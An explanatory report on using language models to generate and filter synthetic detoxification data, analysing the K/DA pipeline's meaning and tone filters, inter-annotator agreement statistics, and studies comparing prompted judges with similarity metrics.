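# Language models as filters for their own synthetic data: judging preserved meaning and implicit offensiveness

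## What does it mean for a language model to filter its own data?

Text detoxification is the task of rewriting an offensive sentence as an inoffensive one with the same content. Moderators can already detect and delete abusive comments, but deletion also removes whatever else the commenter had to say. Researchers train detoxification models on examples, and in recent years they have begun using large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write those examples. In some projects the same model then picks which of its own examples go into the dataset. A model prompted to accept or reject items in this way is a filter. To pick well, it must correctly judge whether the rewritten sentence still means what its source meant and whether it has the right tone.

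### Why detoxification needs pairs

The most direct training material is paired data, in which every entry holds an offensive and a neutral version of the same sentence. Each pair shows exactly what should change and what should stay. Without pairs, a developer has only unrelated sets of toxic and neutral sentences, and has to train the model indirectly to preserve content. Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *ParaDetox*, built what they believe was the first paired dataset for English detoxification. Human assessors judged rewrites of 200 test sentences. The model trained on pairs produced a non-toxic, faithful and fluent rewrite in 76% of cases, compared with 37% for the best system trained without pairs.

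For some other changes of style, such pairs already exist. The Bible has translations from different centuries, and Wikipedia's edit history holds biased sentences next to their corrected versions. But pairs of toxic and polite sentences hardly exist, because almost nobody posts an insult and then posts the same remark politely. So Logacheva and colleagues paid crowd workers to write the polite versions. They gave each of 21,000 toxic sentences to three workers and got usable rewrites for 12,610 of them, at a total cost of $811.55.

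That is not a lot of money, but the yield is poor and the work is slow. Three to five people had to check each rewrite. Nobody could rewrite some of the sentences, because they said nothing beyond the insult. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) started from 3,521 toxic German sentences and ended with 1,103 pairs. Offensive slang also changes quickly, so a dataset written by hand becomes outdated and somebody has to pay for a new one.

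A language model can write thousands of rewrites, so a researcher can generate more than needed and throw away the failures. In *K/DA*, Jeon, Jeong and colleagues (2025) reverse the crowd workers' task by starting with neutral Korean sentences and having a model write five offensive versions of each. A candidate is a generated sentence, paired with its source, that nobody has yet accepted or rejected. The share of candidates that a filter accepts is its retention rate. The meaning check that Jeon and colleagues settled on had a retention rate of 48%.

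One of their prompts contains a mild example whose source sentence is "are you good at Rummikub?" (Rummikub is a tile game). One candidate rewrite is a jibe, "are you a total troll at Rummikub?", and another is a compliment, "are you a Rummikub master?" A third, invented for this report, answers the question instead of rephrasing it, "Better than you, which isn't saying much." All three are fluent and on topic, but only the jibe belongs in the dataset.

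Some evidence suggests that discarding candidates helps. Logacheva and colleagues took 500,000 pairs that software had picked out of a large collection of paraphrases and had workers check a sample of 6,000, of which they approved 1,393. A model trained on the approved pairs scored 0.55 on an automatic measure combining non-toxicity, similarity and fluency, while a model trained on the unchecked 500,000 scored 0.48. This is suggestive at best, since the same researchers found that their combined score hardly correlated with human judgments, and the filtering was done by people rather than a language model.

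### One model, three jobs

Building a synthetic dataset involves three jobs: generating candidates, filtering them, and scoring the finished dataset so that researchers can report its quality. Different models or tools can do these jobs. *SynthDetoxM* (Moskovskiy, Sushko et al., 2025) used nine open models to write inoffensive versions of toxic sentences, then selected among them with a toxicity classifier and a measure of sentence similarity. *LLM in the Loop* (Yuan, Nie et al., 2025) used GPT-4o mini for both writing and filtering. K/DA used GPT-4 Turbo for all three jobs, though it also used human evaluators. The concern with combining the jobs is that a model that fails to detect a certain kind of mistake when it writes may also fail to detect it when it filters and scores.

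Yuan and colleagues' results illustrate why it matters to check what a filter did. They began with 11,905 hateful posts. The model initially produced no rewrite for 4,103 of them, and a different prompt recovered 474, which leaves 8,276 rewrites, exactly the size of the published dataset. On these figures, the model's two yes-or-no checks, one for meaning and one for toxicity, discarded nothing and so added no quality control, unless Yuan and colleagues counted rejected rewrites among the initial failures.

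A judge is any model prompted to score or compare texts, and a filter is a judge whose output decides which texts are kept. Other judges give a score, typically from 1 to 5, or choose between two texts, and these formats are not fully interchangeable.

If a judge gives the Rummikub jibe a 3 for offensiveness, someone still has to pick a cut-off before the score can be used to accept or reject it. An accept-or-reject verdict needs no such step because the wording of the prompt sets the cut-off, but the verdict doesn't show whether a candidate passed barely or easily. A choice between two texts has no cut-off. A competent judge will pick the jibe as more offensive than the compliment, but it also has to pick one when both texts are compliments.

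Ranking has the same weakness as the forced choice. Moskovskiy and colleagues multiply each candidate's non-toxicity by its similarity to the source, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and keep the top scorer. Copies of the toxic input and refusals both score low, since a copy has high similarity but low non-toxicity and a refusal has the reverse. But if all five candidates are bad, one of them still ranks first. Moskovskiy and colleagues therefore also discard any rewrite that does not reduce toxicity enough, whatever its rank.

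### The two tests

A candidate has to pass tests of both meaning and tone. In *MultiParaDetox* (2024), which extends the ParaDetox method to new languages, crowd workers applied these tests by answering the questions "Do these sentences mean the same?" and "Is this text offensive?"

Checking whether a rewrite preserves meaning requires comparing it with its source, because the two should say the same thing apart from the intended change of tone. "Better than you, which isn't saying much" works as a jibe, but it fails as a rude rewrite of a polite question because it answers the question instead of restating it. A detoxification model trained on that pair would learn to turn rude answers into polite questions.

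The exemption for tone makes this test harder to apply, because an insult nearly always adds some content. "Are you a total troll at Rummikub?" does not literally mean the same as "are you good at Rummikub?" Under Jeon and colleagues' scoring instructions, extra words that depart from the source do not lower the score as long as they contribute to the toxicity and the overall meaning survives. A judge therefore has to ignore added meaning that contributes to the toxicity and catch any other added meaning. ParaDetox workers faced the same problem when making sentences inoffensive, and could decline one if removing the offence would change its meaning.

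The tone test depends on the direction of the rewriting. If the aim is a clean sentence, anything harmless enough passes. K/DA aims for implicit offensiveness, which means insult or contempt expressed without openly abusive words, for example through mockery, slang that only insiders understand, or a swear word misspelled to get past software. A sentence can therefore fail by being too mild, like the compliment, or too explicit, like the same question with an ordinary swear word added. Explicit sentences fail because existing datasets already contain plenty of open abuse (*MultiParaDetox* collects only explicit toxicity).

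| Candidate for "are you good at Rummikub?" | Same meaning? | Within the band? | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "are you a total troll at Rummikub?" | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| "are you a Rummikub master?" | Yes | No, harmless | Reject |
| The same question with a common swear word | Yes | No, openly abusive | Reject |
| "Better than you, which isn't saying much." | No | Yes | Reject |

Jeon and colleagues found that bland topics tended to produce candidates below the band and controversial topics candidates above it, so both limits exclude candidates. A band is also an awkward fit for their 1 to 5 scale of implicit offensiveness, because harmless and openly profane sentences both score 1. A low score alone doesn't show which kind of sentence received it.

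### Measuring whether two judges agree

A filter can err by keeping a bad candidate (false acceptance) or discarding a good one (false rejection). To count these errors, researchers usually compare the filter's decisions with those of human annotators. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a small table of 100 items and two annotators. The same table could represent a filter and a person judging 100 candidates.

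| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter accepts | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Filter rejects | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of items with matching verdicts, here (20 + 50) / 100, or 70%. It doesn't correct for chance matches, which are frequent when one answer is much more common than the other. In an extreme example from Artstein's chapter on annotation, two people search 19,000 words for a rare pattern and each marks 200 words, with no overlap. They still agree on 98% of the text. Strict filters create the same imbalance between answers. The strictest tone prompt in K/DA kept 3.2% of candidates, and two judges who each accepted 3.2% at random would agree about 94% of the time.

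Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck. In the table the filter accepts 40% of candidates and the person 30%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would accept 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the items and both would reject 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, which makes 54% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance divided by the agreement that was available beyond chance:

κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

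A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers label ranges in between with words such as "moderate" or "substantial", but James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, points out that the thresholds are not universally accepted.

Kappa does not show the direction of the errors, which is its most important omission for anyone building a dataset. The filter in the table keeps 40 candidates, and the person would have rejected 20 of them, so half the finished dataset is bad by the person's judgment. If the two annotators' labels were swapped, kappa would be the same, but the filter would keep 30 candidates, 10 of them bad, and the share of bad data would fall to a third.

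Kappa also depends on the mix of items, an effect that Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) call prevalence in *The Kappa Statistic*. Two judges might agree on 90 of 100 items and split their 10 disagreements evenly. Kappa is 0.80 if they agree on 45 acceptances and 45 rejections, but drops to 0.44 if they agree on 85 acceptances and 5 rejections, because chance alone then accounts for most of the agreement. Comparing the kappas of two filters that worked on very different batches of candidates is therefore risky.

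With more than two annotators, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which averages agreement over every pair of annotators on every item. If two people accept the jibe and a third rejects it, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item's agreement is a third. Chance agreement is calculated from all annotators' pooled labels, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies. As Artstein and Poesio note, Fleiss' kappa strictly generalises an older coefficient, Scott's pi. The average doesn't show who disagreed, so one careless annotator can produce the same score as a real dispute about what counts as mockery.

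Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a paper on how inconsistently models judge, uses it because it handles any number of annotators, missing data and ordered scales. For the table above, alpha is 0.344, slightly below Cohen's kappa. It is more useful for 1 to 5 scores, where the researcher can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The result depends on how the researcher sets these distances, which can't be seen from the alpha value alone. Human assessors in ParaDetox reached an alpha of 0.67 on whether a rewrite kept the original content.

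Correlation is a weaker standard than any of these. It measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman correlation uses only their order. If a judge rates every candidate exactly one point higher than a person does, their scores correlate perfectly but never match. A pipeline that keeps everything the judge scores 4 or higher would then keep every candidate the person rated 3.

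Two raters can agree closely and both be wrong, however their agreement is measured. Artstein and Poesio compare this to two witnesses who share a prejudice. James notes that models are often more consistent than human raters while still reproducing systematic biases, so consistency is weak evidence in their favour. Yuan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.55 for their filter's verdicts on meaning and 0.72 for its verdicts on toxicity, but these figures measure agreement with other software. The filter was compared with a similarity score with a cut-off at 0.70 and a toxicity classifier that let through anything scoring under 0.9. A veiled insult could well score under 0.9, and if the filter misses it too, the shared error raises kappa.

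## How did the K/DA pipeline filter its own output?

Unlike Yuan and colleagues' filter, K/DA's filters discarded most candidates. Jeon and colleagues published the filter prompts they compared, the share of candidates each prompt kept, and average scores for the kept pairs. Readers can also use those figures to work out roughly what the filters discarded.

### From forum comments to five candidates

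The neutral sentences come from a Korean collection of informal social media messages. When a language model rewrites such sentences unaided, its output tends to be too mild, and its slang is only as recent as its training data. Jeon and colleagues therefore supplied GPT-4 Turbo with real forum comments. They gathered 185,968 comments from three Korean forums and kept 92,953 after removing duplicates, image-heavy content and comments shorter than four words or longer than 50.

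Software then converts each comment and neutral sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each neutral sentence, it retrieves the comments with the closest embeddings, and GPT-4 Turbo writes five candidates, using zero, three, five, seven and nine of those comments. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.

No single number of comments suits every sentence. If the forums contain little about a topic, the extra comments will be off topic, and the model may work them into the rewrite anyway. With too few comments, the candidates lack variety. Other researchers have trained a model to choose the number, but that takes extra data and training. Jeon and colleagues instead generate all five versions and use the filters to select among them. When they had GPT-4 Turbo rank the five by implicit offensiveness, the versions with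 zero or three comments came first most often, but those with seven or nine also came first in a good share of cases. The drawback is that the quality of the dataset depends heavily on the filters, because this design produces irrelevant candidates on purpose.

Jeon and colleagues identified three ways candidates fail. In some, the model answers the source instead of rewriting it. A comment that all the writer can do is slap on moisturiser produced "Even Chanel cream wouldn't fix that ugly face." Other candidates are irrelevant, as when a wish for an older or younger sister becomes a wish for two insulting stereotypes. Others are harmless, as when "You think being slim is too important" became a sensible warning against equating slimness with health. This often happens when the source is a factual statement or a request for information.

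A meaning filter is supposed to remove the answers and the irrelevant candidates, and a tone filter then removes the harmless ones. The tone filter should also reject open swearing, which is not among the three listed failures.

### The meaning filter

Jeon and colleagues call meaning preservation "consistency." Their filter for it is a prompt that gives GPT-4 Turbo the neutral sentence, five candidates, two or three classes with definitions, and one or two worked examples. The model must output only a class for each candidate, without reasoning first. Jeon and colleagues compared three versions of this prompt and a combination that keeps a candidate only if two of the versions accept it. GPT-4 Turbo then scored the kept pairs from 1 to 5 using G-Eval, a method of prompting a model for scores.

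| Meaning prompt | Classes offered | Kept | Consistency | Implicit offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | None | 100% | 3.804 | 2.331 |
| Context Shift | Context maintained; context shifted | 47.89% | 4.182 | 2.092 |
| QA and Paraphrasing | Paraphrasing; question-answer; arbitrary relationship | 64.20% | 3.853 | 2.332 |
| QA | Question-answer; arbitrary relationship | 64.26% | 3.479 | 2.403 |
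| Context Shift combined with QA and Paraphrasing | Must pass both | 34.80% | 4.223 | 2.263 |

Context Shift did best of the three single prompts. It labels a pair "context maintained" if the two texts have nearly the same overall meaning, apart from tone or toxicity, and "context shifted" if the candidate responds to the source or criticises it. QA and Paraphrasing discarded 36% of the candidates, but the average rose only from 3.804 to 3.853, a difference smaller than the statistical uncertainty in the two averages.

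The QA prompt made the data worse. It offered only two classes, "question-answer" for candidates that respond to the source and "arbitrary relationship" for everything else. "Are you a total troll at Rummikub?" doesn't answer "are you good at Rummikub?", so by the prompt's definition it belongs under "arbitrary relationship". But in the ordinary sense of the word, a close rewording isn't arbitrarily related to its source. Jeon and colleagues found that when GPT-4 Turbo didn't treat a faithful rewrite as arbitrary, it labelled the rewrite as an answer, and the filter discarded it. The filter would have kept a candidate on an unrelated topic, because that does fit "arbitrary relationship".

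A short calculation supports this explanation. If a whole batch has average score m, and a filter keeps a share r of it with average score k, then the discarded candidates must average

(m − r × k) / (1 − r)

For the QA prompt, the average score of the discarded pairs was (3.804 − 0.6426 × 3.479) / 0.3574, or about 4.4, compared with 3.479 for the pairs that were kept. By GPT-4 Turbo's own scores, the filter was discarding better candidates than it kept. The result is approximate because the averages come from samples, usually of 500 pairs, but sampling error is far too small to explain the gap.

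The QA prompt and the QA and Paraphrasing prompt kept almost exactly the same share of candidates, yet their consistency scores differ by 0.37, so strictness doesn't explain the difference either. The prompts differ only in the "paraphrasing" class and its example.

The Context Shift prompt also has a gap, since an irrelevant candidate neither keeps the source's meaning nor responds to it, and so fits neither definition. This seems to have done less harm, because "context shifted" sounds like the right label for an off-topic candidate, and Jeon and colleagues' examples of correct rejections include several such candidates. With both prompts, GPT-4 Turbo apparently relied on the class names when no definition fit. The QA prompt did worse because the candidates without a natural class were the good ones.

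By the same formula, the average consistency of Context Shift's own discards is about 3.5, which is surprisingly high. The scoring instructions give 1 to sentences that preserve nothing and 4 or 5 to those that preserve everything, so many of the discards must have scored well. Either the filter rejected many good candidates or the scorer rated bad ones too highly, and we can't tell which from the averages.

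The combined prompt gives another reason for caution. The Context Shift prompt accepted 47.89% of candidates, the QA and Paraphrasing prompt accepted 64.20%, and 34.80% passed both. Both prompts therefore rejected 22.71%, so their verdicts matched on 57.5% of candidates. Random verdicts with the same acceptance rates would match on 49.4%, which makes Cohen's kappa about 0.16. The same model judged the same candidates for the same purpose, but when the classes changed, its verdicts agreed only slightly more often than chance. Jeon and colleagues don't report this kappa, and it assumes that all three percentages refer to the same candidates.

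They rejected the combination because it kept too few candidates. Its consistency score was also only 0.04 higher than that of Context Shift alone, a difference within the margin of error.

Context Shift applies "nearly the same" meaning loosely. In its worked example of a maintained context, the source says that a man's wife earns good money, and the rewrite insinuates that she earns it by selling adult content. In another accepted pair, the source reads "But it still bothers me", without saying what "it" is, and the rewrite complains about obnoxious men. Jeon and colleagues' rules permit both additions because they are insulting. But a detoxification model trained on the second pair would learn to delete the subject of a complaint along with the insult.

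### The tone filter

Jeon and colleagues had to define implicit offensiveness before they could filter for it. They had GPT-4 Turbo sort 1,000 forum comments, and it labelled 22% as explicitly offensive, 23% as implicitly offensive and 55% as neutral. They then divided the implicit group into mockery (36%), slang specific to a community (53%) and disguised swear words (11%). Earlier definitions had concentrated on mockery, so they widened theirs to include the other two. The percentages depend partly on how well GPT-4 Turbo recognises implicit offensiveness, an ability the filter also needs.

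In the tone prompts, Jeon and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the source and the candidate and asked what the candidate added to it. They again tried three versions of the prompt.

| Tone prompt | Classes offered | Kept | Consistency | Implicit offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory Detection | Critical tone; other tone | 63.24% | 4.060 | 2.622 |
| Tone Classification | Implicit; negative; neutral | 18.60% | 4.198 | 2.166 |
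| Multi-meaning Relationship | Implicit; just negative; ambiguous positive; multi-positive; single meaning; unable to determine | 3.20% | 4.212 | 3.159 |

The version they adopted, Derogatory Detection, uses the widened definition. Its prompt replaces mockery with disparagement based on characteristics such as gender, region or politics, and any one of the three kinds is enough for the "critical tone" label. A fourth item is supposed to exclude sentences that are entirely positive or openly profane, but the published English is garbled. Read literally, it means that a sentence must not "exclude an explicit curse word", which is the opposite of the filter's purpose. The Korean run probably used a Korean prompt, so this may only be a translation error.

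Tone Classification used a vaguer definition, under which "implicit" meant anything that might slightly insult a person or group. It discarded more than four-fifths of the candidates, and those it kept scored lower for implicit offensiveness than unfiltered candidates did. Jeon and colleagues conclude that their fuller definition was crucial. That may well be right, but GPT-4 Turbo's instructions for scoring implicit offensiveness list the same three things to check for as the Derogatory Detection prompt, and this shared wording biases the comparison in that prompt's favor.

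Multi-meaning Relationship was the most elaborate of the three prompts. GPT-4 Turbo first had to decide whether the candidate could carry several negative meanings, several positive meanings or only one. If it found several negative meanings, it rated the candidate's negativity from 0 to 5, and the filter kept candidates between 2.5 and 4. Neither of the other prompts set both a minimum and a maximum score. The filter kept a very small share of candidates, probably in part because a disguised swear word usually has a single meaning, so the prompt would exclude a whole category that Jeon and colleagues wanted.

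Its score of 3.159 is the highest in the table but also the least certain. The standard error is 0.264, about five times that of Derogatory Detection, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.6 to 3.7. The sentences it kept scored only 2.127 for overall offensiveness. It is odd for sentences to be much more implicitly offensive than offensive overall, which suggests that the two scores are not on the same scale.

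Jeon and colleagues observe that the tone filters kept fewer candidates as the number of classes rose from two to three to six. But the definitions changed at the same time, so the number of classes may not be the cause. The meaning prompts don't follow this pattern. The QA and Paraphrasing prompt has three classes and kept more candidates than the Context Shift prompt, which has two.

Jeon and colleagues chose the Derogatory Detection prompt as a compromise. The other two prompts were better at discarding inoffensive candidates but also discarded many implicitly offensive ones.

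### What the two filters did together

If the tone filter ran only on candidates that had already passed the meaning filter, about 30% passed both (0.4789 × 0.6324). This is an inference, because Jeon and colleagues report only the separate retention rates. But all three tone filters left consistency between 4.06 and 4.21, close to Context Shift's 4.182 and well above the unfiltered 3.804, as one would expect if Context Shift had run first and removed the bad pairs. The reported scores for the finished dataset are also identical to those for Derogatory Detection. The finished dataset has 7,555 pairs, which at a 30% retention rate implies roughly 25,000 candidates, or five for each of about 5,000 neutral sentences.

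The Context Shift filter lowered implicit offensiveness from 2.331 to 2.092, and the Derogatory Detection filter then raised it to 2.622. Jeon and colleagues don't explain the initial drop, but it probably happened because Context Shift removed candidates that answered or criticised the source, which are often the rudest. Someone replying to a remark about moisturiser can insult the person who made it, while someone restating the remark has much less opportunity to be rude. Overall offensiveness across the meaning prompts fits this explanation. It was highest (2.464) for the QA prompt, which had the lowest consistency, and lowest (2.043) for the combined prompt, which had the highest consistency.

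If the filters ran in sequence, the formula for discarded candidates gives averages of about 1.2 for both implicit and overall offensiveness among the sentences the tone filter rejected, on a scale that starts at 1. Open profanity would have raised the overall score, so almost all of these sentences were harmless, and GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts agree well with its scores here. However, the filter seems to have removed very few explicit sentences, either because few reached it or because it let them through.

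The sentences that the tone filter rejected were faithful to their sources, with an average consistency of about 4.4, since a bland paraphrase easily preserves meaning. Discarding them lowered the overall average slightly, from 4.182 to 4.060.

### How good was the finished dataset?

Jeon and colleagues compared K/DA's pairs with four other Korean datasets and report that K/DA had the highest implicit offensiveness. Its lead over KODOLI, a hand-labelled collection of online text, was small: 2.622 against 2.554, a difference about the size of its standard error. They also describe K/DA's overall offensiveness as the lowest of the group, but BEEP, a set of comments on entertainment news, scored lower, at 2.300 against K/DA's 2.719.

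K/DA scored 4.060 for consistency, against 1.393 and 1.458 for the two other datasets with paired sentences. But those datasets pair a comment with an abusive response to it, so their creators never intended the two sentences to mean the same thing. The comparison still shows why such data is poor for training detoxification models. A model trained on K/DA's pairs did better on K/DA's test sentences than models trained on either of the other datasets.

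An average of 2.622 is modest for a dataset of implicitly offensive sentences, since the scoring instructions assign 2 to 3 to sentences with some potentially offensive elements that are not clearly implicitly offensive. Fifteen Korean speakers rated a sample of 50 pairs much higher, at 4.196, though they used a more detailed scoring guide than GPT-4 Turbo did. Their own choices mostly matched the filters' decisions.

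In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) later had three native speakers independently review all 7,555 pairs so that they could reuse the dataset. All three accepted 5,160 pairs (68%). The reviewers checked for ten possible faults that went well beyond meaning and tone, such as real names and corrupted text, so the remaining 32% is not an error rate for K/DA's filters.

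Some of the faults expose a weakness in the pipeline. Lee and colleagues found "neutral" sentences that were already rude or sarcastic, and neither K/DA filter checks the source sentence on its own. When reviewers rejected a source, they removed every pair built on it. Another of their rules conflicts with K/DA's purpose because it excludes toxic sentences that lack explicit offensiveness, which could easily include good implicit insults. None of the ten rules covers whether the two sentences in a pair have the same meaning, so the review doesn't test the meaning filter.

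### Other models and English

Jeon and colleagues repeated the process with two much smaller models that anyone can download, Trillion-7B and Gemma2-9B, partly because they worried that results from a commercial model would be hard to reproduce. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4 Turbo, and a later OpenAI list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes the model, so other researchers can presumably no longer rerun the original filters.

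Each small model wrote and filtered its own candidates, using the same retrieved comments and prompts. The GPT-4 Turbo figures are for the finished Korean dataset.

| Model that wrote and filtered | Overall offensiveness | Implicit offensiveness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.719 | 2.622 | 4.060 |
| Trillion-7B | 3.374 | 2.683 | 2.756 |
| Gemma2-9B | 3.011 | 2.285 | 3.682 |

Jeon and colleagues call the results competitive. That is fair for implicit offensiveness, where Trillion-7B matched GPT-4 Turbo, perhaps because its developers trained it with a focus on Korean. On consistency, GPT-4 Turbo's candidates scored 3.804 before any filtering. Neither small model's pairs reached that score even after filtering, and Trillion-7B's fell short by more than a point.

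In the published examples, Trillion-7B turned "My parents hate it" into an insult calling the parents pro-Japanese, which drops the original statement. Gemma2-9B repeated the sentence and added swear words, which keeps the meaning but is too explicit for a dataset of implicit insults. A good meaning filter should reject the first output, and a good tone filter should reject the second. But each model both generated and filtered its own candidates, and Jeon and colleagues give no retention rates or unfiltered scores for these runs. It is therefore unclear whether the small models were poor filters or wrote so many bad candidates that even a decent filter would have passed many of them. Running GPT-4 Turbo's filters on Trillion-7B's candidates would have separated the two explanations.

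For the English run, Jeon and colleagues took neutral sentences from everyday conversations, retrieved slang from 234,166 forum sentences and translated the filter prompts. This produced 539 pairs, of which they scored 500. Implicit offensiveness averaged 2.269, well above the 1.834 for ToxiGen, a machine-written English dataset that also aims for implicit toxicity. Consistency averaged only 2.559.

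That figure is hard to reconcile with the filter's labels. If the translated prompt kept Context Shift's classes, the filter had labelled all of those pairs as having nearly the same meaning. Yet when GPT-4 Turbo scored them, their average fell in the range defined in its instructions as partial preservation. The English pairs that had passed the filter also scored far below the unfiltered Korean candidates.

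In this case the score looks more trustworthy than the verdict. One of the four English examples that Jeon and colleagues publish starts from a remark about a pretty good meal at Olive Garden, an American restaurant chain. The accepted rewrite begins "Wow, I can't believe you willingly subjected yourself to" and goes on to insult the food. It is a reply criticising the source, which is what Context Shift's "context shifted" class describes. A second example changes "my friend" to "your friend", so it is also a reply.

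Jeon and colleagues suggest that machine-generated datasets generally preserve context less well than human-written ones, and the human-written ParaDetox did score 4.382 on the same measure. But their Korean dataset, also machine-generated, scored 4.060. They also mention that they did no prompt engineering for English. The choice of source sentences may have contributed, because a remark from a conversation invites a reply. The filter still accepted candidates that its own definitions should have excluded. Without a retention rate or a score for the unfiltered English candidates, we can't tell whether it removed most of the replies or hardly any.

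## Can a model tell whether a rewrite keeps its source's meaning?

K/DA's English run shows that a prompted model can fail at this task. The usual alternative is a similarity measure, software that scores how alike two sentences are. Yuan and colleagues checked their filter against one, and Moskovskiy and colleagues used one to choose between candidates. Similarity measures need very little compute, so prompting a large model only makes sense if it judges meaning better.

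### Measuring similarity

The simplest measures count shared words. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, calculates what share of a text's one-word, two-word, three-word and four-word sequences also occur in a comparison text. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and applies a penalty for short texts. In translation, the comparison text is a version written by a person, called a reference. Researchers who rewrite sentences in a new style rarely have references, so they often compare the rewrite with its source instead.

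Compared with "are you good at Rummikub?", the polite question "Are you good at chess?" gets a far higher BLEU score than the jibe "Are you a total troll at Rummikub?", even though chess is the wrong game. The chess question shares four of its five words and three of its four word pairs with the Rummikub question, and its score is 0.67. The jibe shares four of its seven words, two of its six word pairs and none of its longer sequences, so its score is practically zero.

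Embedding measures get past the exact wording. The software calculates the cosine of the angle between the source's embedding, u, and the rewrite's, v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. BERTScore gives each word an embedding that depends on the surrounding sentence, matches it with the closest word in the other text and averages the similarity scores of the matches. BLEURT is a neural network trained to predict human ratings of similarity. All three can treat "film" and "movie" as synonyms, which BLEU can't. But an embedding also reflects tone, so making a sentence ruder tends to lower its similarity to the source even if nothing else has changed.

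One of K/DA's candidates rewrites "home shopping is totally an elderly people thing" with a mocking name for old people, but still makes the same claim about the same people. Another turns the wish for a sister into a wish for two insulting stereotypes. It also keeps the sentence structure and replaces the nouns, but now the speaker wants something else. A similarity measure detects substituted nouns in both cases. It can't distinguish between them because its input doesn't include the writer's intention to change only the tone.

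### A test with planted errors

Despite this flaw, earlier studies had found that similarity measures matched human judgments about as well as prompted models did. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, suspected that the test data was responsible. Most of it consists of outputs that rewriting systems happened to produce. If the successful outputs also stay close to the source, a similarity measure will appear to measure whether meaning is preserved.

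They therefore built a set of 500 rewrites with the opposite pattern. Each source sentence has one rewrite that changes the style a lot but keeps the content, and another that stays closer to the original wording but contains a content error. Each error replaces or omits a key detail, or adds one that the source doesn't support. One source sentence is about the president of China having lunch with the Brazilian president. The faithful rewrite describes the lunch in much grander language, while the faulty one barely changes the wording but replaces the Brazilian president with the first lady.

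GPT-4o mini generated 400 of the rewrites, which make headlines catchier, emails more polite, requests more persuasive and informal messages formal. Pauli and colleagues wrote the other 100 by hand. Half of these make news headlines more positive, and half detoxify sentences from ParaDetox. Three workers rated every rewrite from 1 to 5 for how well it preserved content unrelated to the style change. They largely agreed about which rewrites had lost content (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.768).

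The prompted judge was Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Its prompt contained the source, the rewrite, the intended style and a reminder that content unrelated to the style should stay the same. Pauli and colleagues say they used the 70-billion-parameter version, but their appendix gives the name of the 8-billion version, so the model's size is uncertain. The table shows how well each measure correlated with the human ratings. The figures for ordinary system outputs are averages over five older datasets.

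| Measure | Ordinary system outputs | Planted errors, all six tasks | Planted errors, detoxification only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.62 | 0.01 | −0.13 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Prompted Llama 3 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

BERTScore was slightly better than Llama 3 at judging whether ordinary outputs kept their source's meaning. On outputs with planted errors, Llama 3 did far better than anything else, and cosine similarity was useless.

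A simplified calculation shows how a measure can fail like this. Suppose a similarity score starts at 1 and falls by the size of the style change plus the size of the content error. A rewrite with a style change of 0.4 and no content error scores 0.6, the same as one with a style change of 0.1 and a content error of 0.3, so the measure can't separate them. Among ordinary outputs, the style change might stay at about 0.2 while the content errors range from 0 to 0.5. The score then drops from 0.8 to 0.3 as the errors grow, and the measure seems to work well.

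The planted set is unrealistic in its own way, because by design the bold rewrites are the faithful ones. A measure that rewarded boldness alone would have done well on it. Llama 3 can't have relied on that shortcut, since it also reached 0.64 on ordinary outputs, where rewrites that stayed close to the source were usually rated well. Still, a fairer set would have included bold rewrites with errors and timid ones without. Pauli and colleagues also report scores by task rather than by type of error, with no separate category for negation, so their results don't show whether Llama 3 catches a swapped name more reliably than a missing detail.

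Detoxification was Llama 3's weakest task of the six, with a correlation of 0.72. With only 50 rewrites, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.55 and 0.83. The other handwritten task, positive headlines, had the next lowest correlation (0.80), so the errors people planted may just have been harder to spot than those GPT-4o mini planted. All 50 rewrites also remove an insult, whereas K/DA's filter has to judge rewrites that add one.

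Pauli and colleagues also proposed a cheaper method that doesn't ask the model for a verdict. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, so they calculated how probable each word of the rewrite is under three instructions: rewrite the source in the new style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. They kept the highest of the three probabilities for each word and averaged the logarithms:

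C = (1/n) Σ log max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat)

In the jibe, "Rummikub" is probable because it repeats the source, and "troll" may be probable if the instruction is to sound mocking. In "are you good at chess?", "chess" is improbable under all three instructions, so it lowers the average. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the method reached 0.57 on all the planted errors and 0.49 on detoxification. It would probably do worse as a filter for insults, because any word typical of mockery would count as preserved content, regardless of what it implied about someone.

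### Detoxification in nine languages

Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, got a less favorable result for prompted judges. Their main dataset comes from a competition in which 20 systems detoxified 100 sentences in each of nine languages. It contains 16,600 pairs of a toxic sentence and a rewrite, and native speakers had marked whether the two meant the same. The researchers prompted six models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, to make the same judgment. They compared the models' answers with an embedding measure on the outputs of six of the 20 systems.

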